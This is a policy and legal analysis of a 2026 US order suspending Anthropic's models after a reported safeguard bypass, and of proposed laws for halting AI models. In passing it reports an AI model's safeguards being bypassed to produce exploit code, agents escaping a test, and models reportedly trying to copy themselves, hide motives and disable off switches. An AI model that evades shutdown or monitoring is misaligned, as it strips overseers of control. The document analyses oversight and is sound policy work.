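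At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a license before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model. This included its own foreign employees in the United States. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), by Spencer Fane, a law firm that represented a customer in a suit over the order, puts the time to comply at roughly 90 minutes. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality that quickly, so it switched off both models for everyone.

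On June 26, the government let more than 100 American companies and agencies use Mythos 5 again. On June 30, Lutnick lifted the remaining controls, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

### How a letter can require a license

Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department, through its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), decides which goods, software and technology need a license before they leave the country. The regulations also cover technology shared with foreigners inside the United States. If an American company shows controlled technology to a foreign engineer in California, that counts as an export to the engineer's home country, called a "deemed export."

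BIS usually sets these controls through published rules, but it can also notify a company by an "is informed" letter that it needs a license for certain transactions. The requirement takes effect at once, without public comment, and BIS keeps the letter private. Commerce has used these letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*.

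Lutnick's letter cited two powers, which the law firm Mayer Brown explains in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other allows BIS to require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. The license requirement applied "until further notice," and Anthropic could apply for a license through a BIS website. If it gave a foreign user access without a license, it risked criminal and civil penalties.

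Accounts differ on whether this letter is public. Just Security wrote in June that the government had disclosed neither the order nor its legal basis, and Perez still described the directive as unpublished in October. But *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, reports that Bloomberg published the letter on June 16. *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg story reprinted by News Times, also quotes from it. The legal basis has therefore been public since mid-June, although Commerce itself does not appear to have released the letter. Lutnick did not explain in the letter why the restrictions were necessary, so the factual basis is still missing.

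### Whether using a model is an export

People who use Fable 5 never receive its weights. The Harvard essay argues that it is hard to call their access a "release" of technology, because BIS said in 2016 that potential access does not count unless it reveals the technology. BIS had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the internet is not an export. In January 2026, the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access. The bill suggests that many legislators thought Commerce lacked that power, though legislators sometimes pass bills only to remove doubt.

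Commerce's best answer may be distillation, in which someone asks a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. If enough questions can transfer a model's abilities, giving someone access to the model resembles exporting it. The Harvard essay replies that ordinary software raises the same problem. Companies usually distribute programs in a form that computers can run but people cannot easily read. Engineers can sometimes recover the readable source code, yet the regulations do not treat giving a foreigner the program in its distributed form as a deemed export.

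In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the law professor Rozenshtein (2026) considers another theory, under which some of a model's answers are themselves controlled technology. Instructions for a cyberattack might qualify. This theory would support a ban on dangerous answers, but Lutnick restricted both models entirely. Rozenshtein thinks the order had a plausible legal framework, but that a blanket ban would be justified only if Anthropic's filters were inadequate.

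The order had a stronger legal basis for Anthropic's foreign employees, at least those who worked directly with the weights. But as Rozenshtein points out, the company might have needed some of those people to fix the problem.

The regulations also exempt software that is already widely disseminated, and the Harvard essay says Anthropic could plausibly rely on this exemption. But Anthropic would struggle to claim that it has disseminated the model while also arguing that users never receive it. The exemption matters more for open-weight models, because it could make export controls nearly useless once a developer has published the weights.

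Even if the order was lawful, it did not match the danger, because an American criminal could use the bypass as easily as a foreign spy. If Anthropic had been able to verify its users' nationality, it could have obeyed the order and kept Fable 5 open to every American. A developer that already checks passports could do that under a similar order in the future.

### What the bypass showed

Both sides agree that the bypass worked. Amazon's researchers used it to get Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said the bypass made it possible to operate a cyberweapon. According to Rozenshtein's summary of Sacks's account, Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and the order was a last resort.

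Anthropic, which supports a statutory power to block unsafe releases, replied that the bypass was narrow. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the night the order arrived, the company complained that officials had given it only verbal evidence. It later tested whether weaker models could do the same things. According to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 were among those that found the same vulnerabilities. All eight models tested on the exploit could reproduce it, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5.

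If those results are right, the bypass gave attackers almost nothing new. Judge Wilkey raised a version of this objection in *Ethyl*. The tests are Anthropic's own, and the company had a lot of money at stake. But Commerce does not appear to have published anything that contradicts them, and more than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter urging the department to lift the restrictions. Anthropic also reports that the department's testers, at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), agreed that both Anthropic's old and new safeguards were extremely strong.

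The bypass also does not explain why Commerce stopped Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners. Officials may have been worried about the partners. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports American concern that some had close links to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company. Only one source reports that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos, and Tech Policy Press notes that Anthropic says the government never raised the issue. Such a leak would fit the military-intelligence power much better than the bypass does.

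Without a published finding, it was also hard to rule out retaliation. Earlier that year, the Pentagon had labeled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let the department use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the export order, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other companies' models with similar hacking abilities. These facts do not prove that the order was retaliation, but an explanation from Commerce, like the one EPA had to give for its ammonia limit in *W.R. Grace*, would have made it easier to judge why Commerce chose Anthropic.

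### The case for acting that night

Officials had to decide before anyone could know how serious the problem was. Fable 5 was available to hundreds of millions of people, and its safeguards were the main barrier between them and some of the best hacking skills of any AI model. Amazon, an investor with reason to want Anthropic to succeed, had found a way around the safeguards within days. Even if that bypass was minor, it suggested there might be others. Anthropic itself expected someone to eventually find a "universal" bypass, which would unlock a wide range of harmful abilities.

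Waiting also risked more lasting harm than acting, since Anthropic could restore access but nobody could recall an exploit. *Ethyl*'s reasoning about a small risk of great harm would support a short stop here.

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, defended the order at a House hearing (S&P Global, 2026). He said it was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks, not on a phone call, and cited CAISI as the body that makes such assessments. Mayer Brown doubts much of the legal theory but accepts that public reports of the models' abilities gave BIS some factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence. Just Security points out that Commerce may have had no option but a private order unless the government was willing to consider broader safety rules.

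These arguments justify a pause of a few days better than one of 18 days. Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials on June 15, and the two sides could soon have tested the bypass on other models. The harm from the pause also grew as it went on. Critics quoted by IAPP, a privacy association, said the order had taken the best models away from cyber-defenders. William Reinsch, a former under secretary of commerce for export controls, warns in CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* that strict controls encourage foreign buyers to find or build alternatives. But he also thinks that unregulated access is dangerous and that no technical fix will last, so the same arguments could arise over the next bypass.

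### A voluntary process with an order behind it

Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, which took a much gentler approach. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for frontier models. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models the framework covered, using classified tests of their hacking abilities. Developers could then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners.

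Section 3(c) of the executive order provides that nothing in that section authorizes mandatory licensing or preclearance of AI models. Ten days later, Lutnick's letter required a license. The letter did not strictly contradict the order, because section 3(c) only establishes that the framework does not create such a power, and section 5 preserves agencies' existing powers. The difference may mean little to a developer in practice. Kessler told the House committee that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the voluntary path.

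OpenAI took that path with its next model, GPT-5.6, releasing it first to about 20 partners on June 26. Two White House offices had asked it to limit the release, according to Quartz (2026). Chief executive Sam Altman told employees that the government was approving access "customer by customer." OpenAI argued in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* that this kind of process kept its best tools from people who needed them, including cyber-defenders, and should not become the long-term default. It made the model generally available on July 9.

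A source told Axios that OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before Anthropic withdrew its models (*Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, 2026). What happened to Anthropic may therefore not explain OpenAI's cooperation, although the timing fits. Perez traces the government's influence to voluntary testing agreements that began in 2024.

The request came early enough to keep GPT-5.6 from the public, whereas the order against Fable 5 came three days after release. Because the government issued no order against GPT-5.6, OpenAI's customers had little to challenge in court, and the government did not have to show that the model was dangerous.

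### Getting the order reviewed

Anthropic complied with the order and negotiated. It had recently filed confidentially to sell shares to the public, and *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) notes that open hostility with the administration could have interfered with the sale. General Electric had made a similar argument about Superfund orders.

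Legion LegalTech, an American customer with employees in Canada, sued instead. It had built its legal software on Fable 5. On June 23, it asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its authority under the Export Control Reform Act. It dropped the case after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, so the court never ruled on whether the order was legal.

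Legion might have struggled to get a ruling anyway. The Export Control Reform Act exempts Commerce's decisions from the part of the Administrative Procedure Act that the Sacketts used to challenge EPA. A plaintiff can still argue that Commerce exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution, but it is much harder to argue only that the department's evidence was weak. That exemption is more difficult to defend for a product the public was using openly than for a secret shipment of missile parts, where it may make sense.

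Congress also did not get a review before the models returned. On June 18, two Democratic and two Republican House members sent Lutnick 12 questions in a letter published by Rep. Liccardo's office (2026). They asked what evidence Commerce had, whether other models had the same abilities, and what Anthropic had to do to get the restrictions lifted. They also asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public-notice process that the act requires for controls on emerging technology. Kessler later said that "is informed" letters do not necessarily go through the interagency process used for license applications. That does not answer the members' question, because Lutnick had also relied on the emerging-technology power.

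### How the models came back

Lutnick's first letter set no conditions for reopening. Anthropic trained a new filter that it says blocks the reported bypass more than 99 percent of the time. The filter also interrupts harmless coding requests more often. If weaker models could already do what the bypass allowed, the filter made Fable 5 somewhat less convenient for its users and added very little safety.

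The company also made promises that went well beyond the bypass. It agreed to work with the government on standards for future releases and to report malicious activity. In its own announcement, it also promised government testers early access and computing power for their research. Some of this could make future models safer. But an agency that can keep a product off the market without stating its conditions can bargain for things that have little to do with the original danger.

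In the June 30 letter, Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane objects that the letter sets no criteria for reimposing them and guarantees no notice, hearing or appeal. The commitments bind only Anthropic, so other developers cannot tell from them what the government would require.

### Scoring the order

Commerce got its order, and both models went offline within hours. It is not known whether the shutdown prevented serious harm. No public reports describe an attack that used the bypass during the three days Fable 5 was available, and Anthropic's tests suggest that an attacker could have used other models instead.

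| Test | Score | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Poor | Section 303 of the Clean Air Act requires a danger to the public. Lutnick relied on a risk from certain countries' military intelligence, then restricted foreigners from every country and no Americans. |
| Evidence | Poor, on what is public | EPA defended its order against Trinity American with well tests and groundwater data. Commerce has published no findings about the bypass. |
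| Speed | Excellent | The order came about a day after Amazon's reported call. EPA took 99 days after the first accident at Limetree Bay. |
| Review | Very poor | The mining law in *Hodel* gave owners an answer on temporary relief within five days. Anthropic had no such deadline, and no court ruled. |
| Reopening | Mixed | Fable 5 returned in less than three weeks, against 20 months for the Boeing 737 MAX. But the aviation regulator specified the repairs each aircraft needed, while Lutnick's first letter set no conditions. |

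## Laws and bills that would let governments halt an AI model

Anthropic disputed the June 2026 order, arguing that a statute should govern any government power to block unsafe releases and that the process should be "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts" (quoted in Perez). Few such processes exist.

Perez surveyed 40 AI laws, standards and policies and found binding stop requirements in seven: the EU's AI Act, California's AI Transparency Act, two Chinese regulations, two Korean laws and one Vietnamese law. Only the EU law, the Vietnamese law and one of the Korean laws provide a way to stop a system while it is running. The other four use measures such as suspending a service or revoking a customer's license to use a system. As of July 2026, the United Kingdom, Canada and India had no binding AI statute.

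The survey makes stop powers look somewhat rarer among laws than they are, because 12 of its 40 entries are international agreements, technical standards or corporate frameworks, and another 13 are state laws on companion chatbots. The count does not affect Perez's criticism that none of the seven fully explains how to coordinate a stop, what evidence to preserve or when the system may restart.

### The European Union

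The AI Act contains the only binding power in the survey that covers general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of tasks and which companies build into other products. Under *Article 93*, as published by the AI Act Service Desk, the European Commission may request that a provider restrict access to a model, withdraw it or recall it. The Commission has been able to use this power since August 2, 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, has changed other parts of the act, but the official text of Article 93 shows no change.

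According to Perez, a provider that refuses such a request can be fined up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the maximum fine would be €1.5 billion.

The article's only test for withdrawing a model, the harshest measure, is the vague requirement that withdrawal be "necessary and appropriate." By contrast, the Commission can demand safety measures against a systemic risk only after an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern." EU courts would probably tighten the test for withdrawal, because EU law requires official measures to be proportionate.

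The Commission may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make that promise binding in a formal decision and close the case. This would formalize the kind of bargain that Anthropic struck with Commerce. An explanatory paragraph in the act, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, also gives providers the procedural rights in the EU's general product rules. Those rules normally let a company respond before a measure takes effect, except in urgent cases.

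National authorities have separate powers over high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 83* lets them restrict or recall a system over persistent paperwork failures, such as missing technical documentation. Article 82 is much closer to an endangerment authority. If a system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, the national authority must make the operator remove the risk, even if the system complies with the act. Compliance was likewise no defense for Denka under the Clean Air Act.

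The act also requires high-risk systems to have a "stop" button or something similar. Perez points out that the button is for the people supervising the system, and that no public authority has the power to press it. Some developers have signed a voluntary code promising to withhold or withdraw a model whose risks are unacceptable, but each company decides for itself whether the risks are acceptable.

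### Korea, Vietnam and China

Since 2020, the head of any central government agency in Korea has been able to require a company to activate an emergency shutdown "to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies." The company must comply unless it has good cause not to. The danger itself is enough to justify the order, without a violation or a past accident. Perez doubts the power would work in an emergency, because the law spreads it across the whole government and creates no institution to use it. The law also only lets a minister recommend that companies build a shutdown function, so an agency could order a company to activate one it never built.

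Under Korea's AI law, in force since January 2026, a minister can order a company to stop violating its safety duties, but only after an investigation.

Under Vietnam's AI law, which took effect in March 2026, the developer or provider must fix, suspend or recall a system after a serious incident, and officials can also require a suspension or recall. For systems that were already running when the law took effect, officials can act during a transition period if they find a risk of serious harm, even without an incident. Officials can therefore act earlier on old systems than on new ones, which seems backward, since they know less about the new ones.

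China's powers mostly serve to control information. Regulators can suspend a generative AI service if the provider refuses to correct illegal content. Under 2026 rules on humanlike AI services, a provider that discovers a major security threat must limit or stop the service and keep the records. Neither set of rules is designed to halt a model that is resisting its operators.

### California and New York

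In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have given the state a broader power. The bill required developers of the largest models to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" of every copy they controlled, and it let the state's attorney general ask a court for an injunction. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, arguing that it regulated models by their size and cost instead of by how risky their uses were.

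The laws that followed are weaker. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both from 2025, deal mainly with safety plans and incident reports, and Perez found no binding stop requirement in either. The incident reports could still help a state stop a model, because an attorney general who learned of a serious incident from one could sue under nuisance law, as California has done over OpenAI's testing.

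### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917) in the U.S. House of Representatives on July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken out of a test. The bill would require large AI companies to be able to cut off particular users, stop a model from answering requests and shut it down completely. The companies would also have to report certain incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days of learning about them.

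After such an incident, the secretary of homeland security could order the company to take proportionate action, up to a full shutdown. The secretary would first have to consult the secretary of commerce and the director of national intelligence. Four kinds of incidents would count:

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in damage
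- a system hiding its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- loss of control, meaning that the system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend

The secretary must determine that an incident "has occurred," so a well-founded prediction would not be enough. If tests showed that a model could help terrorists make a pathogen, Homeland Security would have to wait for one of these incidents before ordering a shutdown. The environmental statutes exist largely to avoid that wait. Yet the last category could cover minor problems. For example, a chatbot that flattered people to keep them talking might be pursuing an unintended goal.

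The bill might not have covered the July incident, because it excludes events during "red-teaming or other structured testing." Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026) points out that the breach began inside a test and involved a model OpenAI had not released. The government could respond that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and that the agents had left theirs. But the bill does not define "other structured testing," so OpenAI would have a reasonable defense.

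The bill applies to systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, if the company offers the system through an online service or something similar and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Read literally, this leaves out a model in its first year, because it has no earlier revenue, and a developer that only publishes weights. Homeland Security could close both gaps, since the bill requires it to update these definitions every year.

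A company would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider an order, and the department would have five days to answer. Failure to answer would count as a refusal. The company could also ask the D.C. Circuit to review the order, but the order would stay in force meanwhile, and the bill sets no expiration date for it.

A company that defies an order could face penalties of up to $20 million a day, compared with $2 million a day for other violations. Under a separate clause, a violation caused by a technical defect does not count if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. A company whose off switch failed in an emergency might therefore owe no penalty.

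The bill has supporters in both parties. PolicyRisk's *HR9917* lists as cosponsors the Florida Republican Anna Paulina Luna, who joined in September, and several Democrats who joined in October. In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats have elected to their fourth-highest post, wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January. If Congress doesn't, someone will have to introduce it again.

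### The FRONTIER Act

A second bipartisan bill comes much closer to an environmental emergency power. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, also introduced it on July 23. Section 8 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let the secretary of commerce suspend or restrict a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk." The order could cover the model's development, release or internal use, so Commerce could act before the model is released or during an internal test.

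A catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that the model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a weapon that the model helped someone make or release, an attack or serious crime that the model carried out on its own, or the model evading human control. The risk is imminent if it is "present or impending." As in the environmental cases, the risk must be imminent, but the harm could come later.

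The bill partly addresses Judge Wilkey's objection in *Ethyl* that an order protects nobody if the danger would exist anyway. Weapons assistance counts only if it is "not publicly available," though that wording could still cause disputes. In June, Anthropic could have argued that help anyone could get from the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 was publicly available. Commerce could have replied that another clause excludes public information only if people can get it from a source other than a general-purpose AI model.

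Commerce could begin with a provisional order, based on a preliminary determination. It would first have to give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger left no time. The provisional order could last at most 45 days. To continue, Commerce would need to make a written finding that states the facts. It could then issue a final order for 90 days, which it could renew only by making a new finding.

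Suppose Commerce served a provisional order on March 1. The developer would have until March 11 to ask for a hearing, and Commerce would have to hold it and decide within 30 days of the request. At the hearing, Commerce would have to share the information it relied on and show that "adequate evidence" supported the order. If Commerce then issued a final order in mid-April, the developer could challenge it in federal court in Washington under arbitrary-and-capricious review.

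Until then, courts could review the order only on constitutional grounds. Commerce would have to send every order to congressional committees within three days, but it would have to publish only the final orders, not the provisional ones. Under this bill, Commerce could have imposed the entire 18-day June shutdown with an unpublished order that no court could review for weak evidence. The mine owners in *Hodel* had better protection, because they were entitled to an answer within five days when they asked for temporary relief.

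The bill solves several problems that arose under other laws. An order would cover retrained versions of the model unless it specified otherwise, so a developer could not escape it by making small changes, as the Interior Department did with its second drilling moratorium. The order would also have to include the conditions for lifting it, which Lutnick's June letter did not. If a developer was about to disobey, the bill would require a judge to issue an injunction without proof of irreparable harm, which is the kind of clear instruction the Supreme Court looked for in *McKinney*.

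Section 8 would also become the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A repeat of the June order would be unenforceable if it rested substantially on that ground. Commerce might get around this by citing a different ground, such as the risk that a model would reach a foreign military.

Commerce could get some of the evidence it would need from independent verification organizations, which the bill would require the largest developers to hire. Commerce would license these organizations to assess how the developers manage catastrophic risks. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the secretary.

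LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Its effect on state law may be the main obstacle to its passage. As introduced, it would stop states from setting their own transparency, audit and incident-reporting requirements for catastrophic AI risks, and its sponsors were targeting laws like SB 53 and the RAISE Act. On November 19, Trahan's office described a revised version that would keep state laws with stronger protections, but Broadband Breakfast reported later that month that no new text had followed. Even the original version would preserve generally applicable laws, so state nuisance suits against AI companies could probably continue.

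| | EU AI Act, Article 93 | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act, section 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Enforceable since August 2026 | In a House committee | In a House committee |
| Trigger | Withdrawal is "necessary and appropriate" | A listed incident has occurred | A present or impending catastrophic risk |
| Evidence | No standard for withdrawal | The secretary's determination, with no stated standard | A preliminary determination, then a written finding of facts |
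| Who decides | European Commission | Secretary of homeland security | Secretary of commerce |
| Duration | No limit in the article | No limit | 45 days, then renewable periods of 90 days |
| Review | EU courts | Reconsideration within 5 days; D.C. Circuit | Hearing and decision within 30 days of a request; court after a final order |
| Maximum penalty | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $20 million a day | $10 million a day; up to 10 years in prison for willful violations |

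### Whether missing powers are the problem

Perez's incident study helps show what these laws could change. The AI Incident Database held 1,480 incidents in May 2026. Perez used 80 of them to develop a set of questions, then had Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex independently answer those questions for the other 1,400. The study excluded 187 of these because AI was only incidental to the harm, leaving 1,213. Perez set the questions in advance and settled most of the models' disagreements by fixed rules, but wrote those rules after reviewing disagreements on 200 incidents.

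The study counts 972 of these incidents as ones in which nothing interrupted the system, partly because its definition of a stop excludes withdrawing a system after the harm is complete. In one incident, a security robot ran into a small child at a California shopping mall. No court or agency could have acted during the collision, and the study records no stop even though the mall withdrew its robots within days.

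Perez found that in 340 of the 972 incidents, someone could have stopped the system but did not. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle, but nobody had the means or the authority. Perez classified what was missing as legal or institutional in 506 of these incidents and technical in 126.

That total seems to support new legal powers, but the support is weaker for agentic systems, which carry out tasks over several steps with little supervision. Only 5 of the 35 gaps in incidents involving these systems were legal. The other 30 were technical, so a stop order would not have helped unless someone had first built a way to carry it out. This supports the Kill Switch Act's requirement that companies maintain a shutdown capability, but the evidence is thin because 15 of those 30 incidents involved vehicles and only six involved software agents.

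The figures for legal gaps are also less certain than they look. The two models' answers on whether a stop had been feasible matched only about 60 percent of the time, and when Perez rechecked 24 of the harder cases where they matched, five needed correction. The study also had a rule that counted deepfakes and similar content as legal gaps, although Perez acknowledges that platforms cannot reliably screen such content in advance. Someone who gave that problem more weight would call many of these gaps technical.

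### The case against a power to halt

Opponents fear that officials would abuse these powers. *Skynet Panic or Power Grab* (Charles, 2026) warns that the Kill Switch Act would let the government shut down AI "on a whim." That overstates the government's power, since the secretary must determine that an incident has occurred and the company can go to court. But the loss-of-control category is broad, and an administration that disliked a company could probably find some behavior that fits. The suspicion of retaliation after the June order makes this risk hard to dismiss.

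Officials could still abuse existing laws if legislators refused to create a new power. In June, officials used an older law that protected Anthropic less than either bill would. Replacing improvised powers with a narrow one, as the FRONTIER Act tries to do, could leave companies safer from political pressure. The narrow power would work better if courts could also review provisional orders.

Such laws could also entrench the largest companies, which can most easily afford lawyers, auditors and shutdown systems. The Kill Switch Act largely avoids this by exempting companies below a revenue threshold, but a small company can also release a dangerous model. The FRONTIER Act handles this better because its emergency power covers any developer that trains a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, while only companies that earned over $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion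 on AI development in three years must hire a verifier.

Open-weight developers have a stronger complaint, because a company cannot shut down copies of a model that other people have downloaded. A strict duty to be able to shut a model down could therefore amount to a ban on publishing weights, which would favor companies that sell access through their own servers. Supporters could reply that publishing weights is riskier because the model cannot be recalled. This reply is persuasive for a model that could help cause mass deaths, but not for one whose abilities are already widely available.

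Engineers may also be unable to shut down a model when the law requires it. Semafor notes that AI models have already tried to copy themselves, hide their motives and disable their off switches. This is a good reason to test shutdown systems before an emergency, but neither the Kill Switch Act's incident trigger nor its penalties would ensure such testing.

Halting a model also takes it away from people who use it well. TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) raises the problem of business continuity, since a company that runs its operations on a model could lose them overnight. One supporter, quoted by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, argues instead that developers who can shut down their agents will "ship faster" and win more customers. That may be true for ordinary malfunctions, but a reliable off switch does little for customers if the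 government uses it by mistake.

Both bills allow partial stops, which would reduce these losses. Homeland Security would have to consider requiring that companies can switch essential operations to a backup or an earlier version of the model. Commerce could limit an order to particular users, purposes or means of access, so a hospital might still be able to use a model after the public lost access.

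## Free speech limits on stopping a release

An AI developer has a free speech argument that a company polluting a river lacks, because a model is software and mostly produces text. The First Amendment forbids the government to abridge "the freedom of speech, or of the press." If a model, its code or its answers count as speech, an order against releasing it may be a prior restraint, which is a government order that forbids speech before it is published. Courts are more suspicious of prior restraints than of almost any other limit on speech, including punishment after publication.

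An agency that acts before any hearing would also lose the support of *Ewing*, which covers only cases about property.

### The Pentagon Papers

In June 1971, the New York Times and the Washington Post began publishing a classified history of American decisions on Vietnam, and the government asked the courts to stop them. The U.S. Supreme Court refused, six to three, in *New York Times Co. v. United States* (1971). Its short joint opinion held that any prior restraint faces a "heavy presumption" against its validity, and that the government had not overcome that presumption.

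The justices then gave their reasons in separate opinions. Justice Stewart agreed that some of the documents should stay secret, but could not say that publishing them would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country or its people. Only Justice White joined Stewart's opinion, but later judges have often used its wording as the test.

Justice Brennan was stricter. He objected that the government had claimed only that publication "could," "might" or "may" cause harm. He would have refused even a temporary restraining order without proof that publication would inevitably and immediately cause something like the loss of a troopship at sea. The waste and drinking-water laws apply to anything that "may present" an endangerment. That wording helps EPA act against a landfill, but it falls far short of the proof Brennan would have required to block publication.

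White expected publication of the documents to do substantial damage, but he still voted for the newspapers, partly because Congress had not authorized such an injunction. He warned that the government might be able to prosecute them afterward. A statute authorizing injunctions would therefore help a government stop a release. The threat of prosecution would help less with open weights, because nobody can recall them once they are released.

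### The hydrogen bomb article

In February 1979, The Progressive, a left-wing monthly, sent the Department of Energy a draft article on how a hydrogen bomb works and asked it to check the technical details. The author, Howard Morland, was a freelance writer with little scientific training and no security clearance. He had pieced the design together from public sources, interviews and visits to weapons plants. The department replied that parts of the article were secret under the Atomic Energy Act, which covers data on weapon design no matter who works it out. It offered to help rewrite those parts, but the magazine refused, and the government sued on March 8.

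In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), Judge Robert Warren of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin heard both sides and issued a temporary restraining order the day after the government sued. He issued a preliminary injunction on March 26, relying on written statements from experts whom neither side could cross-examine. Hans Bethe, a Nobel Prize-winning physicist, swore that the public literature did not contain the design concepts in the magazine's article on the hydrogen bomb. The secretaries of state and defense warned that publication would help the weapon spread. A physicist at a government laboratory answered for the magazine that any competent physicist could work out the same information from an encyclopedia entry.

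Warren accepted that the article was probably not a do-it-yourself guide, because building a hydrogen bomb takes a large industry and many skilled people. But only five countries had the bomb then, and he thought the article could help a medium-size country avoid mistakes and get it sooner. He reasoned that wrongly stopping the magazine would seriously infringe its rights but could be corrected later, while wrongly letting it publish could result in "thermonuclear annihilation for us all." This is close to the reasoning in *Ethyl*, where a small chance of a very great harm could count as a danger.

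Warren also distinguished the Pentagon Papers, which were historical, and noted that this time the government had a specific statute to rely on. He found that the article met Stewart's test. That is hard to accept, because another country would have needed years to build the bomb, so the damage was neither immediate nor certain. His comparison of errors could justify a restraint whenever the feared harm is large enough, however weak the evidence. But a judge who waited for certainty could never stop the publication of a weapon design in time.

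The injunction lasted about six months. During that time, a researcher for the American Civil Liberties Union found a mistakenly declassified report on bomb design in the Los Alamos library, but Warren refused to lift the order. Then, on September 16, a Madison newspaper printed a letter from Chuck Hansen, a computer programmer who had worked out his own design as a hobby. The government dropped the case, and the Seventh Circuit dismissed the appeal on October 1 in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979). According to The Progressive, Morland's article became the cover story of its November issue.

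The government's order delayed one article but couldn't stop someone else from publishing similar information. An order against releasing one developer's weights would have the same weakness if another laboratory was about to publish a comparable model.

Parker (2009) writes in *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)* that Warren's opinion is still a precedent for cases about classified information. But no appeals court reviewed it, so other judges do not have to follow it. The Atomic Energy Act itself might apply to a model that reveals nuclear weapon designs. Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024) surveyed existing government powers in *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* and thought the Act was somewhat unlikely to be used to license models without new legislation.

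### Whether code is speech

A developer's argument against a release order has three premises:

1. Code is speech.
2. Weights are code.
3. An order against release targets the content of that speech.

The last premise matters because courts apply a stricter test to laws that regulate speech based on what it says. Under this test, called strict scrutiny, the government must show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. If a law regulates speech for some other reason, such as how loud it is, courts apply intermediate scrutiny, which requires an important interest and a reasonable fit between the law and that interest.

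The precedents on code come from a dispute over encryption in the 1990s. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, had written an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to publish it. The State Department told him Snuffle was a munition and he needed an export license. The Commerce Department later took over the rules, which let people export printed code freely but required a license for the same code on a disk or the internet if foreigners could get it.

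In the Ninth Circuit's *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), two of three judges struck down export licensing rules for encryption software as a prior restraint. They reasoned that source code, which programmers write, is expression because people can read it and use it to explain ideas. They also objected to the licensing process. Officials could refuse a license whenever an export might conflict with national security or foreign policy, which the judges called "boundless discretion." The agencies had 90 days to decide or refer the application to the president, who had no deadline. Applicants could not challenge a refusal in court.

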